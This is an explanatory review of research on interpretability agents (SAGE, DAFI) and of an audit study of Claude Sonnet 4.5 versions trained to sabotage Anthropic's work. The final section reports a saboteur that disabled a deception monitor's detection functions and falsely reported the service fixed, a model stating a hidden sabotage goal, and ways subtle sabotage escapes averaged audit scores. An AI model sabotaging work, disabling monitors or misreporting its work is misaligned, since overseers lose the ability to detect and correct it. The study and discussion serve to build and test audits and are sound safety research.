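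Han and colleagues report two scores. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences based on the explanation, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature to at least half its highest level in the starting texts. For predictive accuracy, a language model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of new texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

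Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy, compared with 0.30 for labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. On predictive accuracy, SAGE averaged 0.71 and the Neuronpedia labels averaged 0.64. The gain was larger on generative accuracy, the score that most resembles SAGE's own method of writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature.

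Generative accuracy can be high even when an explanation is badly incomplete. Suppose a feature responds to both padlocks and passwords. Sentences written from an explanation that mentions only padlocks would all activate the feature, so the explanation would get a perfect score. Predictive accuracy should penalise the omission, but only if the new texts mention passwords.

The paper's one ablation varied the number of starting explanations. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with 5, 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. Han and colleagues recommend 10, because 15 used 19% more tokens per turn for almost no gain. They don't give an error for these figures, so even the improvement from 5 to 10 could be chance.

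It also isn't clear what the ablation varied. The set-up describes ten example texts and four starting explanations, but the ablation lists ten starting explanations as the default. If the ablation varied the texts, its result is about the number of examples, not the number of competing explanations. Either way, tripling the number added only 0.019. All three versions included the testing loop, so the result tells us little about the loop's value.

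### DAFI and the effect of features on output

An explanation of when a feature activates can also miss what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DAFI, an agent that investigates both. One feature in Gemma 2 activates on text about tourism, but when DAFI strengthens it, the model becomes more likely to write the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another activates on "progress" and makes British forms such as "whilst" more likely, which has no apparent connection to "progress". Among 215 features for which DAFI had good descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. SAGE's explanation of such a feature could score perfectly without mentioning the feature's effect.

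DAFI therefore writes three descriptions, each with its own score. The input score uses one set of prompts that should activate the feature and another of similar prompts that shouldn't. If *A* is the share of the first set that activates it and *B* is the share of the second that doesn't, the score is

2*AB*/(*A* + *B*).

This is low if either share is low, so a description can't score well by being very broad or by predicting that nothing activates the feature. The output score rises when a description covers tokens the feature makes more likely and falls when it covers tokens the feature makes less likely. For the functional score, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the third description connects the two sides. A feature passes if all three descriptions reach set thresholds.

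Liu and colleagues tested several changes to an agent's set-up on trained networks. The table shows the average scores before and after each change.

| Change | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFI's refinement rounds | 250 | 83.3 to 93.3 | 32.5 to 69.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Larger budget for Claude Code | 25 | 84.0 to 94.0 | 35.0 to 54.8 | 2.8 to 4.0 |
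| Lessons from earlier features, on a new model | 100 | 75.3 to 80.5 | 41.7 to 49.0 | 3.1 to 3.4 |

Refinement raised the share of features that passed from 8% to 80%. More attempts alone wouldn't explain this increase, so the feedback must have helped the agent. DAFI could use up to ten refinement rounds but averaged 2.92 per feature, so it made fewer than a thousand attempts on the 250 features. If each attempt had succeeded 8% of the time, about 80 features would have passed, but 200 did.

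The second row is a rare test of longer runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, used 3.1 million tokens per feature with a restricted budget and 13.3 million without a limit. All its scores were higher without the limit, although the sample is small. On a separate set of 100 features, DAFI used 0.76 million tokens and matched Claude Code's functional score, with a similar input score and a higher output score. Using a scaffold designed for the task may therefore be far more efficient than giving a general agent a bigger budget.

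DAFI also keeps notes on which revisions worked and turns them into general advice. Working through 120 features raised its pass rate on 50 others from 58% to 92% and reduced the number of rounds it needed. Most of the gain came from the first 20 features. The advice also helped on Qwen3, a different language model, but not as much.

DAFI usually starts with activating texts from Neuronpedia. It can instead run each of roughly 256,000 tokens through the model, one at a time, to find which ones activate the feature. The initial input score was 82.1 with Neuronpedia's texts and 72.7 with single tokens. After refinement, the scores were 91.4 and 88.5, so refinement closed most of the gap.

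Testing single tokens can also miss a feature. One feature responded to no token on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" before every token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". FIND's agents had the same problem with narrow concepts, except that their tests lacked the right word rather than the right context.

All of these gains are in the scores that DAFI optimizes, as with SAIA's predictiveness score. Liu and colleagues also report the scores from the best round, so luck may have raised them. The notes from earlier features could contain real lessons about features or just tricks for satisfying the judge. Tests that the agent never saw would help to tell which.

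Liu and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against another model and two researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. The two researchers, who rated 40 features, agreed with the judge's functional decisions in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. This agreement is good evidence that the explanations look right to people who know the field, but people can also find a wrong explanation plausible.

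A test outside the loop is more informative. Liu and colleagues used DAFI's descriptions to choose features for steering Gemma 2 towards 500 concepts. Over a range of thresholds for how many features to keep, the chosen features scored 23.2% better than the full set and 30.5% better than those chosen by an existing filter. The descriptions therefore help with a practical task, but the comparison doesn't show which part of DAFI produced the gain.

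### An audit of five versions of Claude

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of a real audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two benign versions for comparison. All five knew about Anthropic's internal code and projects. To train the saboteurs, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to sabotage real internal tasks, then removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning and trained on the responses. They also trained one saboteur on documents that described its behaviour and gave a motive for it.

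Petri, the agent whose summaries had distracted AuditBench's investigator, held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, based on about 700 written scenarios. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results. He put the probability that a model would try to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32. He also had direct evidence from one saboteur, which had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception. It made the program's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed.

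Petri's own summary report and average scores exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always correctly flagged the evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but the agent lost it when combining thousands of results. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, barely higher than for a model that never sabotages anything. Reading the 20 highest-scoring conversations would reveal the problem immediately, and the researcher found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

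The averages were even less useful because the benign models also misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against the released model's.

Changing the scaffold to pass the worst conversations to the agent that writes the final report might easily fix this, but Petri's most alarming summaries didn't help the AuditBench investigator overall. That investigator was a small model with an open question, though, and the scenarios were ill-suited. The researcher knew he was looking for sabotage and had years of relevant experience, or at least regularly played the same role in Anthropic's audits. A stronger agent with a more specific question might do as well, but nobody has published that comparison.

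Treutlein and colleagues didn't vary the agent's tools or scenarios in the audit, and they didn't test the researcher without the agent. The researcher and agent together succeeded on these five models, and the agent's report alone was not enough, but we don't know which parts of the set-up were necessary.

The saboteurs were also not trained to hide their behavior from an auditor. Two of them were trained on examples of a model attempting subtle sabotage, but they were still sometimes blatant. In one conversation, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. A model with AuditBench's training against confession might not have written that, although the researcher also found sabotage in the actions of all three saboteurs.

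A saboteur that made its work only slightly worse would be much harder to catch, because each flaw could pass for an honest mistake. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance on Anthropic's tasks with its performance on similar tasks elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues say they haven't seen their agents do this kind of investigation effectively with their current tools.
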